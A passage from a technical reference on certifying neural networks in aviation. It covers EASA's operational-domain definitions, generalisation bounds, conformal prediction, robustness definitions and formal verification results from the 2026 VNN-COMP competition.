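Two data sets can agree on all six camera parameters and still look different. One might show runways surrounded by farmland, and the other city airports with a straight road beside each runway. That difference could easily affect the network, but EASA considers it impossible to codify every background.

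In its first study with Daedalean, EASA proposes addressing this with a distribution discriminator, a function D that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. D must be high for data sets from that distribution and low for data sets from elsewhere. The team can check both requirements without labelling any corners, since it only needs to know where each data set came from.

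For the camera, the team could hold back images from several flights and check that D accepts them. It could then check that D rejects images such as night approaches or pictures from a car's dashboard, but these would be easy to reject. Daytime approaches over a kind of landscape that the ODD excludes would be a harder and more useful test.

Even a good discriminator learns the intended distribution from a reference set, so it cannot show that the reference set was adequate. If all the reference images show European airports in summer, the discriminator will accept another set of European summer images, and the team will learn nothing about winter. It is still useful for showing that two data sets differ in ways nobody listed.

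A team can also restrict the background indirectly by limiting the ODD to, say, forty named runways and photographing each one in every season. New buildings would still appear, but the problem would be much smaller, though the product would also be less useful to the airline.

Another option is to list only the features that are likely to matter. Werner describes classifying concepts as necessary, supportive, irrelevant or false-positive. For the camera, the runway's edges might be necessary, its approach lights supportive, and a straight road a false positive that the data should deliberately include. This is difficult because, as Werner acknowledges, developers of deep networks often don't know which patterns in the data the network depends on.

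### An ODD from the concept of operations

Werner's framework derives the ODD from expert knowledge. Its example is PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions. To save memory, PYCASX uses neural networks, one for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones.

The developers first wrote a concept of operations and used it to define the OD. They then listed the system's functions, identified those that a network would perform and derived an ODD for each network. For both domains they used a table modelled on ISO 34503:2023, a standard for describing the operating conditions of automated road vehicles. The table groups conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements (such as other aircraft) and marks each one as included or excluded. The developers treat anything missing from the table as irrelevant to the system and must validate that assumption.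 For the ODD they added columns for each parameter's distribution and source sensor.

Some parameters differ between the OD and the ODD. The vertical network needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes, not their absolute altitudes. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time horizon is at most 60 seconds, so the two can close a gap of at most 10,000 feet. The ODD therefore allows relative altitudes from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

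The finished table for the horizontal network has 18 rows, although the article's text gives 16. Werner compares it with MLEAP's ODD for the same task, which consists of six numerical ranges. MLEAP's version doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so it would admit data from helicopters, and it omits how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which may change the best advice. But the comparison doesn't show that a network developed from the longer table performs better. The framework was validated mainly by its own developers, who checked it against EASA's objectives and judged that it met eight of eleven requirements fully and three partly.

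The table also has weaknesses. It sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research, and assumes that GPS has no error. Taken literally, an ODD with a reaction time of zero covers no encounter with a human pilot. The distribution column is empty except for parameters with a constant value, because the developers had not yet collected the data. The format also has no place for dependencies between parameters, such as the camera's rule about visibility and distance.

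### An ODD from recorded data

Dependencies are the main reason to try the opposite approach, which starts from recorded operating states and calculates the ODD around them. Four of Werner's co-authors also worked on *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), which explores this approach.

Each recorded state aᵢ is a list of parameter values. The method assigns it a bump-shaped function, equal to 1 at the recorded state and falling towards 0 with distance:

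αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

Here k runs over the parameters, and vᵢₖ controls how wide the bump is for each. The method then combines all N bumps into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A new state x belongs to the ODD if its affinity α(x) reaches a threshold. Two bumps that each contribute 0.6 at x give α(x) = 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The algorithm sets the widths from the spacing of the data, so that bumps join up where records are dense and stay narrow around isolated ones. It sets the threshold using held-out records, so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar states. If the team has records from outside the intended domain, the algorithm shrinks nearby bumps until the affinity at those records falls below a set limit.

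A simpler method would draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, but this shape also includes any holes in the data. In a test with a region deliberately removed from the vertical system's domain, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after it was given other points from the region as examples to exclude.

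The researchers also tested the method on collision-avoidance systems with known ODDs, using a million test states for each. The recall in the table is the share of test states inside the known ODD that the method accepted, with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of states like the recorded ones.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
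| Test states inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted states that were inside it (precision) | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| States inside it that the method accepted (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted a state from outside the known ODD, but it rejected 41% of the valid states for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one. Both rates are far above 10% because the recorded states miss large parts of the known ODD. Half the test states were slight variations on recorded ones, so the recall probably overstates how much of the whole domain the method recovered. Both known ODDs consist of simple ranges with no dependencies, so the evidence that the method can capture dependencies comes mostly from artificial shapes, where it did much better than the hull on a curved domain and on one with two separate parts.

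An ODD drawn from data inherits the data's gaps. If the camera team recorded no snow, snow will be outside the ODD. If it never recorded the surface, the ODD won't have a parameter for it. The completeness check also becomes circular, because the team would be comparing the data with a domain calculated from the same data.

Christensen and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the result reflects where data are dense, and that unsafe conditions stay inside the ODD if someone recorded them as valid. They reply that the method should support expert work, especially for older or complex systems that nobody can describe fully, and that its output is one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. The method is also cautious where data are sparse, so a gap in the data is more likely to reduce availability than to let the system operate in unknown conditions. These are reasonable arguments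 for using the method as an aid, but not for replacing an independently written ODD with it.

It also does not solve the problem of image backgrounds, because it needs numerical parameters to start from. The researchers left out neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs, since each would need its own assurance and ODD. The same objection would apply to EASA's discriminator if a team built it as a neural network.

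Werner would use existing data to discover missing parameters but warns against generating the ODD from data alone, and finds EASA's guidance unclear on whether that is allowed. A team can write the ODD first and then compare it with one calculated from data. Recorded states outside the ranges set by experts may reveal a wrong limit or a faulty sensor. Where the experts include a region but the data contain no examples, the team has to find out whether those conditions never occur or whether no flight has recorded them on camera.

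## Accuracy: what can be promised about unseen inputs

With data that fit the ODD, the runway-camera team can start to estimate how often its network will be wrong on new images. An answer might count as an error, for example, if any corner is more than two pixels off. The in-sample error is the share of errors on the training images, and the out-of-sample error is the share to expect in operation. The generalisation gap is the difference. A network that had memorised its training images would have an in-sample error of zero but could still fail on half of all real approaches, a gap of 50 percentage points.

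Two objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper deal with this gap. LM-04 calls for a quantifiable bound on it, and LM-14 for a check of that bound against the test set. Such a bound has the form

P(G < ε) ≥ 1 − δ

or, read aloud, "with probability at least one minus delta, the gap is below epsilon". The probability concerns the luck of data collection. If δ is 0.05 and a hundred teams each collect their own images and train their own network, about 95 or more should end up with a gap below ε. The rest may have a much larger gap, and nothing in the bound would tell a team that it was one of them. The gap is also an average over all images, so a small ε is compatible with a network that always fails at one particular airport.

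### Bounds from the training data

Training selects the weights that fit the examples best, and some of that fit is luck. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, probably at least one gets all ten right, but that person is no better than anyone else at predicting the eleventh. Similarly, when training selects from a huge number of functions, the one it selects may fit the examples partly by chance, so the classical bounds depend on how varied that family of functions is.

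Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to measure this variety in 1971. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that it can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can split three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row, but they cannot do the same for any four points. For n training examples and VC dimension d, EASA gives the bound as

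G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

With a VC dimension of one million, ten million examples and δ = 0.05, the calculation goes as follows.

1. 2n/d is 20, and ln 20 is about 3.0, so the first term is about 3.0 million.
2. 1/δ is also 20, so the second term is about 3.0.
3. Dividing the sum by ten million gives 0.30, and the square root of that is about 0.55.

As far as this bound shows, a network that made no errors on ten million training images might therefore be wrong on more than half of new ones. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. The 95% confidence requirement barely affects the result, since the second term is a millionth of the first. EASA concedes that bounds of this kind are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out tighter ones.

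In the two-year MLEAP project, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis checked whether other published bounds do better on aviation tasks. Their final report is EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). They calculated four bounds for each of three applications, once before training and once with information from the trained network.

| Application | Weights per network | Four bounds before training | Four bounds after training |
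|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Finding dents in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 holds for every network and is worthless. It will also pass the check in LM-14, because any test result confirms that a gap is below 4,642. *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, points this out and concludes that such bounds give no acceptable assurance about unseen data. It estimates that tight bounds would need more than a billion training examples. Its executive summary describes the bounds as precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones.

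The collision-avoidance bounds are tight because each small network had more than 13 million training examples. But those examples are the entries of a finite table that the networks have to reproduce, so the bounds worked best on the task where unseen inputs matter least. Even there, a small generalisation gap was not enough to ensure correct advice. The networks give each possible manoeuvre a cost, and the system advises the one with the lowest. Two costs may differ by only 1%, so a slight error in either can change the advice.

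### Bounds from held-out images

The test images had no influence on the weights, so the variety of functions that the network could have become no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, applies directly. For n independent test images, the chance that the test error understates the out-of-sample error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

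ε = √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin ε is about 0.012. If the network is wrong on 2% of the test images, its out-of-sample error is below 3.2% with 95% confidence, regardless of how many weights it has. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The images must also be independent, so if the 10,000 images are frames from only 50 approaches, the margin is closer to 17 percentage points.

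A team can test several networks on the same images if it fixes the list of networks beforehand. For k networks, 1/δ becomes k/δ in the formula, so testing a hundred networks raises the margin from 1.2 to about 2.0 points. This correction does not work if the team looks at the test errors, adjusts the network and tests again, because the list is then no longer fixed beforehand. EASA warns that a team that does this may need a new test set.

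Researchers have meanwhile made bounds from the training data much tighter. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, ignore the weights and use the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. They tried the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object:

1. They trained a helper network on four fifths of the training images.
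2. For each image in the remaining fifth, they found the training images with the most similar last-layer numbers and let these vote on the label. The vote was wrong on 5.7% of the images.
3. They counted how often the helper network disagreed with the vote, which was 1.8% of the time.
4. On separate images, for which they needed no labels, they counted how often the helper disagreed with the final network, which was 1.2% of the time.

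The final network can be wrong only if the vote is wrong or one of the two disagreements occurs. Its error is therefore at most the sum of the three shares, 8.7%, and allowing for chance raises this bound to 12.4% at 95% confidence. The paper compares the bound with earlier ones, including those of María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) and Mathieu Bazinet and colleagues (2026).

| Images | Bound from | Test error | Bound |
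|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The figure for digits looks best, but it applies to a network that adds random noise to its weights each time it runs, and few engineers would want that randomness in an aircraft.

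This is real progress, since a comparable bound for CIFAR-10 was about 58% in 2022. But a plain test on held-out images still gives a tighter bound. CIFAR-10 comes with 10,000 test images, and if nobody had used them to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality would put the same network's error below 4.3% + 1.2% = 5.5%. The same paper reports a bound of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 with a large pretrained network, but that figure comes from testing a nearest-neighbour vote on about 10,000 held-out images. The newer method is useful where labels are expensive, and its three terms help a developer see where errors come from, but it adds little assurance for a team that can afford a labelled test set. Göring and colleagues write that their bounds should inform the approval of high-stakes systems but not settle it alone.

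### Rates that no test can establish

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare, and a test with no errors allows a tighter one. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p, which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.03%.

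If each hour of operation counts as a trial, this rule requires three billion failure-free hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single system would take about 340,000 years to accumulate them, and one failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone with no initial opinion about a system's failure rate, after seeing it run for t hours without failure, should give it only even odds of surviving another t hours. Both papers are about conventional software, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on how the program was written.

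Accuracy per image is also very different from reliability per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network that is wrong on one image in a million will be wrong about once every 28 hours. One bad image need not cause the aircraft to malfunction, because other software can compare it with earlier images. However, the same low sun or odd marking can spoil a whole run of images, so the team cannot treat errors as independent and put the chance of two in a row at one in a trillion.

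### When operation differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the data. In the haze example from the previous section, a test of 10,000 images would show with 95% confidence that the camera's error is below 6.1%, but the error is 16.6% for the airline that meets more haze.

A change in the inputs can be much harder to spot than haze. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but the accuracy of existing networks still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Hoeffding's margin for the original 50,000 test images is about half a point, far less than the drop. Because of such changes, Cima and colleagues treat a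 check that inputs fit the intended distribution as a prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data.

The camera team can protect itself against a change in the mixture of conditions by testing each condition separately. The coarse grid in the previous section had 486 cells. With 10,000 independent images in each, the margin would be about 2.1 points in all cells simultaneously, at 95% confidence, and each airline could weight the results by its own weather. This would require almost five million labelled images, and it would not address conditions missing from the grid or test images that differ from real ones within a cell.

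### An error rate attached to each answer

The bounds so far describe the network as a whole, whereas a pilot or another computer has to use one answer at a time. Conformal prediction is a construction around a trained network that turns each answer into a range or set with a chosen error rate. For a rate of 5%, the camera team could build it like this:

1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
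2. For each of them, record how many pixels the worst of the four corners is off.
3. Sort these errors and take the 950th smallest, say 2.0 pixels.
4. In operation, draw a circle with a radius of 2.0 pixels around each predicted corner and output the circles.

All four true corners will then lie inside their circles with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new image comes from the same distribution as the 999. In that case, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the 950 smallest with probability 950/1,000. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one gets large circles.

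The error rate holds by construction, as this reference uses the term, but only as an average over both the possible sets of 999 images and the images in operation. Any one set of 999 typically gives a true success rate between about 93.6% and 96.4%. The averaging over images in operation matters more. In the haze example, circles of two pixels would satisfy the 95% guarantee and still miss a corner in 40% of hazy images, when the crew most needs help.

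If the aircraft can recognise haze, the team could calibrate clear and hazy images separately, which would give larger circles in haze that meet the promised rate. The team cannot extend this guarantee to each individual image. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee the rate for each individual input without either making assumptions about the distribution or giving uselessly wide ranges.

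Belkacem and colleagues list conformal prediction, statistical tests and simulation of different scenarios among the analyses that should supplement generalisation bounds. EASA's contractors examined conformal prediction only briefly in the MLEAP project. Their final report notes that the average prediction set grows with the model's out-of-sample error, so the size of the sets might help to assess how well a model generalises, but they thought this needed further work.

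### Exact agreement on a finite domain

A team that can list every input needs none of these statistical tools. The collision-avoidance table has about 600 million entries. At an assumed speed of 10,000 entries per second, a computer could compare the networks with the whole table in about 17 hours. If the team then stores corrections for the entries the networks get wrong, the networks and corrections together match the table at every entry. This is accuracy by construction in the full sense, with no δ and no assumption about how often each entry comes up. The table may still contain bad advice, and a real encounter may fall between two entries.

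Nobody can list every image the runway camera might capture, so the most the team can promise is a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the network is wrong on fewer than 3.2% of images from these conditions". An architecture can only limit how far the predicted corners move when the image changes slightly, and cannot guarantee that they are right in a given image.

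## Robustness: definitions, and proof for a finished network

Even a network with a known error rate can make large errors when an image changes slightly. The network that locates runway corners might place all four correctly in one frame, then misplace one by fifty pixels in the next because of a little sensor noise. Engineers can test for this by adding noise to a few thousand images. For some sets of changes, a program can also analyse the trained network and prove that no change in the set causes such an error. The value of the proof depends mainly on which changes the set contains.

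### What EASA and ISO mean by the words

EASA's *Concept Paper* has three objectives in this area, and in each of them something different varies.

| Objective | What varies | Example for the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | The training: data, labels, random starting weights | The team replaces a hundred training images and trains again |
| LM-12, stability of the trained model | The input, by small amounts expected in operation | Sensor noise |
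| LM-13, robustness in adverse conditions | The input, in difficult or unexpected ways | Fog, an image from outside the ODD, a deliberately altered image |

LM-11 matters to a team that retrains often, because two networks that start from different random weights can have the same test error and still give different outputs for many individual images. But a stable learning algorithm does not guarantee a stable network, since training could produce the same network every time and that network could still be too sensitive to noise.

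For LM-12, the team has to cover the whole ODD, including its edge and corner cases, with disturbances of a realistic size. EASA defines the stability of a model by a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

If two inputs differ by less than δ, their outputs must differ by less than ε. (Here δ is a distance, not the probability from the previous section.) For the camera, ε might be two pixels.

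The ISO/IEC 24029 series divides the subject differently from EASA. It uses robustness as the general term for a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, and treats stability as one aspect of it. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods for assessing stability, sensitivity (how much the output varies over a region), relevance (which inputs influence the output) and reachability (which states a controlled system can get into). A proof that sensor noise cannot move the runway corners by more than two pixels would therefore count as a robustness result under ISO/IEC 24029. In EASA's terms, it would support LM-12 but contribute little to LM-13.

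### Local and global robustness

Researchers who work on proofs usually mean something narrower. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, define local robustness for a network that picks one of several classes, such as "runway" and "no runway". The network calculates a score fᵢ(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest score, written argmax. If c is the correct class for the input x, the network is locally robust at x for the distance δ when

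argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = c for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

For images, the distance is often the largest change in any single colour value. If these values run from 0 to 1 and δ is 1/255, each value may move up or down by up to one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, independently of the others. The largest δ for which the decision stays the same is the maximal safe radius. An adversarial example at a distance of 0.02 shows that the radius is below 0.02, and a proof for 0.01 shows that it is at least 0.01.

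Some definitions require only that x′ gets the same class as x, whether or not that class is correct.

Global robustness extends the requirement to every pair of inputs within δ of each other. No network that ever gives two different answers can meet it over all possible images. An image that the network classifies as "runway" can be faded into one that it classifies as "no runway" in 255 equal steps, with no colour value changing by more than 1/255 per step. The answer must change at some step, and the images just before and after that step violate the requirement.

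A workable definition must allow for this boundary. One option is to add a third answer, "unsure", and forbid only a direct jump between "runway" and "no runway" within the distance δ. The fade then passes through a band of unsure images. Another option is to let the numerical scores change by at most ε. EASA's formula already has this form, so it suits the corner coordinates, which can shift gradually. It suits the yes-or-no answer about whether a runway is in view only if the team applies it to the score behind that answer.

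### A small distance and a foggy day

Local robustness for images usually covers a box, in which every colour value varies separately within the same narrow limits. Fog changes all of them together, and some much more than others. A simple model of uniform fog blends each value v with the brightness of the fog, here 0.8:

v′ = t·v + (1 − t)·0.8

The number t is the share of light that gets through. With t = 0.7, three parts of an image change as follows.

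| Part of the image | Clear air | Fog | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White runway marking | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Asphalt | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Dark trees | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The foggy image is 0.21 away from the clear one, more than fifty times 1/255, so a proof for 1/255 does not cover it. Raising δ to 0.21 would include the foggy image, but it would also include images in which the markings drop to 0.39 and the asphalt rises to 0.51. The markings in those images are darker than the asphalt, whereas fog can only reduce the contrast between them, here from 0.30 to 0.21. A network could handle this fog well and still fail on other images in such a large box.

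Treating t as the input makes more sense. For a fixed image, v′ is a linear function of t, so engineers can put the fog formula in front of the network as an extra layer and check every t from 0.7 to 1. The proof then covers one line through the space of images and holds only for this fog model, whereas real fog gets thicker with distance.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual contest between verification programs in which both approaches appear. In one set of problems, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using an image taken from the aircraft. The researchers placed an image generator in front of the network, so the combined system has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine programs solved all 60 problems. Their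 results hold for images that the generator can produce, which may differ from real camera images.

Another set of 100 problems covers a camera that moves in a room. Its creators turned each movement into limits on every pixel, giving movements of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. Several programs solved 99 of the problems, but real robots move their cameras much further.

### A two-input network by hand

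The main methods of proof already differ on a network small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, two units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, ·) is a ReLU, or rectified linear unit. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the output y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose each input may vary by up to 0.1 and the specification requires y to be at least 0.7.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in turn.

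1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7. It is always positive, so h₁ has the same range.
3. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₂.
4. y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Since 0.6 is below 0.7, this method cannot confirm the requirement. It has not found a violation either, because the lower bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

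A better method keeps the expressions in x₁ and x₂ and substitutes numbers only at the end. Both units are positive throughout the box, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Subtracting gives y = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the requirement holds. This method proves the requirement for variations of up to 0.15 in each input, which is the true limit, while interval bounds prove it only up to 0.075.

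A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it always reaches an answer and is right when it reports a violation. Interval bounds are sound because the true output never leaves the calculated range. They are incomplete, as the failure to prove y ≥ 0.7 shows.

### Undecided units

The substitution worked because both ReLUs were on the positive side everywhere in the box. If each input varies by 0.5 instead, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The second ReLU is then undecided, meaning it outputs zero for some inputs and a positive number for others, so no single linear expression describes it.

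Linear relaxation encloses such a unit between two straight lines. If z is the value that enters the ReLU, with lower limit l < 0 and upper limit u > 0, then Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the lines as

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, it is 0.75z + 0.375. To get the lowest possible y, we subtract the highest possible h₂:

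y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.375 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.375

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, where it is −0.25. Interval bounds give −1. The true minimum is 0.

The lower line affects the upper bound on y. With α = 0, the bound is y ≤ x₁ + x₂, which can reach 2.5. With α = 1, it is y ≤ 2x₂, which never exceeds 2, the true maximum. Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, a program can adjust α to find the tightest one. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, does this for whole networks at once on a graphics processor.

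Adjusting α cannot improve the lower bound here. If the requirement were y ≥ −0.1, linear relaxation would still fail to prove it, although it is true. Branch-and-bound proves it by splitting the problem into two cases.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit passes its value on, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5.

Both results exceed −0.1, so the proof is finished. In a larger network, each case may contain further undecided units. The program calculates bounds for each case, drops the case if the bounds settle the question, and otherwise splits it again. Given exact arithmetic and unlimited time, this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

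Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, like the switches in the analysis of the braking network, while units that are always on or always off add none. The number of undecided units depends on both the network and the size of the box. In the example, it is zero for variations up to 0.25, one up to 0.75 and two beyond that. In deep networks, loose bounds in one layer also widen the ranges in the next, so more units there appear undecided.

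The way a network is written matters too. Over the original small box, h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and a designer could replace it with

1.5 + max(0, h₁ − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − h₁)

This always equals h₁, but it contains two undecided ReLUs. One set of problems in the competition includes networks rewritten to have more undecided units while computing the same function. The two leading programs still solved all 120 problems in that set, but others solved far fewer.

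No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. The competition includes a set of logical puzzles from that class, converted into ReLU networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

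### What verifiers managed in 2026

The regular part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program solves it by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems (94%), with proofs for 1,982 and violations for 1,182. The table gives its results on seven of the sets. Where the organisers do not state a time limit per problem, the limit shown is the total time allowed divided by the number of problems.

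| Task | Weights and constants | Time per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
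| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The largest network had all its properties proved, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves nearly every unit decided. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their attention layers, which weigh parts of the image against each other, contain multiplications and exponentials that are harder to enclose between straight lines.

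The overall figure of 94% also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them involve tiny networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Without them its share is 91%. However, the photograph sets exclude images that a simple method could already verify, so ordinary images would be easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with only 16 regular sets, so the overall shares from the two years are not comparable.

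The second row is probably the most relevant to an aircraft manufacturer. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a part will last. Some of the properties limit how far the estimate may move when a few readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to be monotonic or to stay within a given range. Seven programs settled all 62 problems, and 17 of the properties were false.

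Image networks are further from practical use. Konstantin Kaulen supplied six networks trained in a way that makes proofs easier, and checked each on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the checks ran out of time. The best of these networks for CIFAR-10 photographs at δ = 2/255 classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved local robustness for 66.0%.

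Each of these proofs covers only images close to one particular image. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they appear "limited to local evaluations". Even thousands of such proofs would not cover an ODD. If the runway's edge shifts by one pixel between two frames, some pixel values change by the full contrast between marking and asphalt (0.30 in the fog example), so the second frame lies far outside the box around the first.

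Statistics can fill part of this gap. If nobody had used those 10,000 images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality from the previous section would imply, with 95% confidence, that the network is both correct and locally robust on at least 64.8% of new images from the same distribution. This guarantee is meaningful, but 64.8% is far too low for a landing system.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

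A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from the program in fourth place and one from the winner. A wrong proof is especially hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other program reported more than 123. The creators of this set had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have done very well, and the score alone doesn't show whether ACT made a breakthrough. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets.

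SobolBox, another entrant, can give correct answers without proving them. It samples many inputs, searches for the extremes of the output and, if these satisfy the property, reports that the property holds. Its author calls these reports high-confidence but unsound. It got every answer right on two of the sets, and two answers wrong on another, which contained image generators.

Vibecheck, which placed second, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. DO-178C normally requires developers to qualify a tool if its output replaces a verification step that nobody repeats. Qualifying code that an AI system wrote would be awkward. If verifiers produced proofs that a much smaller program could check, engineers would only have to trust the checker. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

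### From the verified network to the deployed one

Verifiers often reason about real numbers, whereas computers round, and this can undo even a flawless proof. Consider a unit that adds a large constant and subtracts it again:

y = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

For x between 0.9 and 1, exact arithmetic gives y = x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 0.9. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the computer rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216 and returns y = 0.

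Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors of this kind in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) to build networks that a supposedly complete verifier judged wrongly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, but a dishonest supplier might. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that ordinary networks are also vulnerable. They searched for inputs close to the limit of what a verifier had certified and found adversarial examples that its proof had ruled out.

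The competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the organisers have run each counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a program that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules make borderline cases reproducible without settling which answer is right on other hardware.

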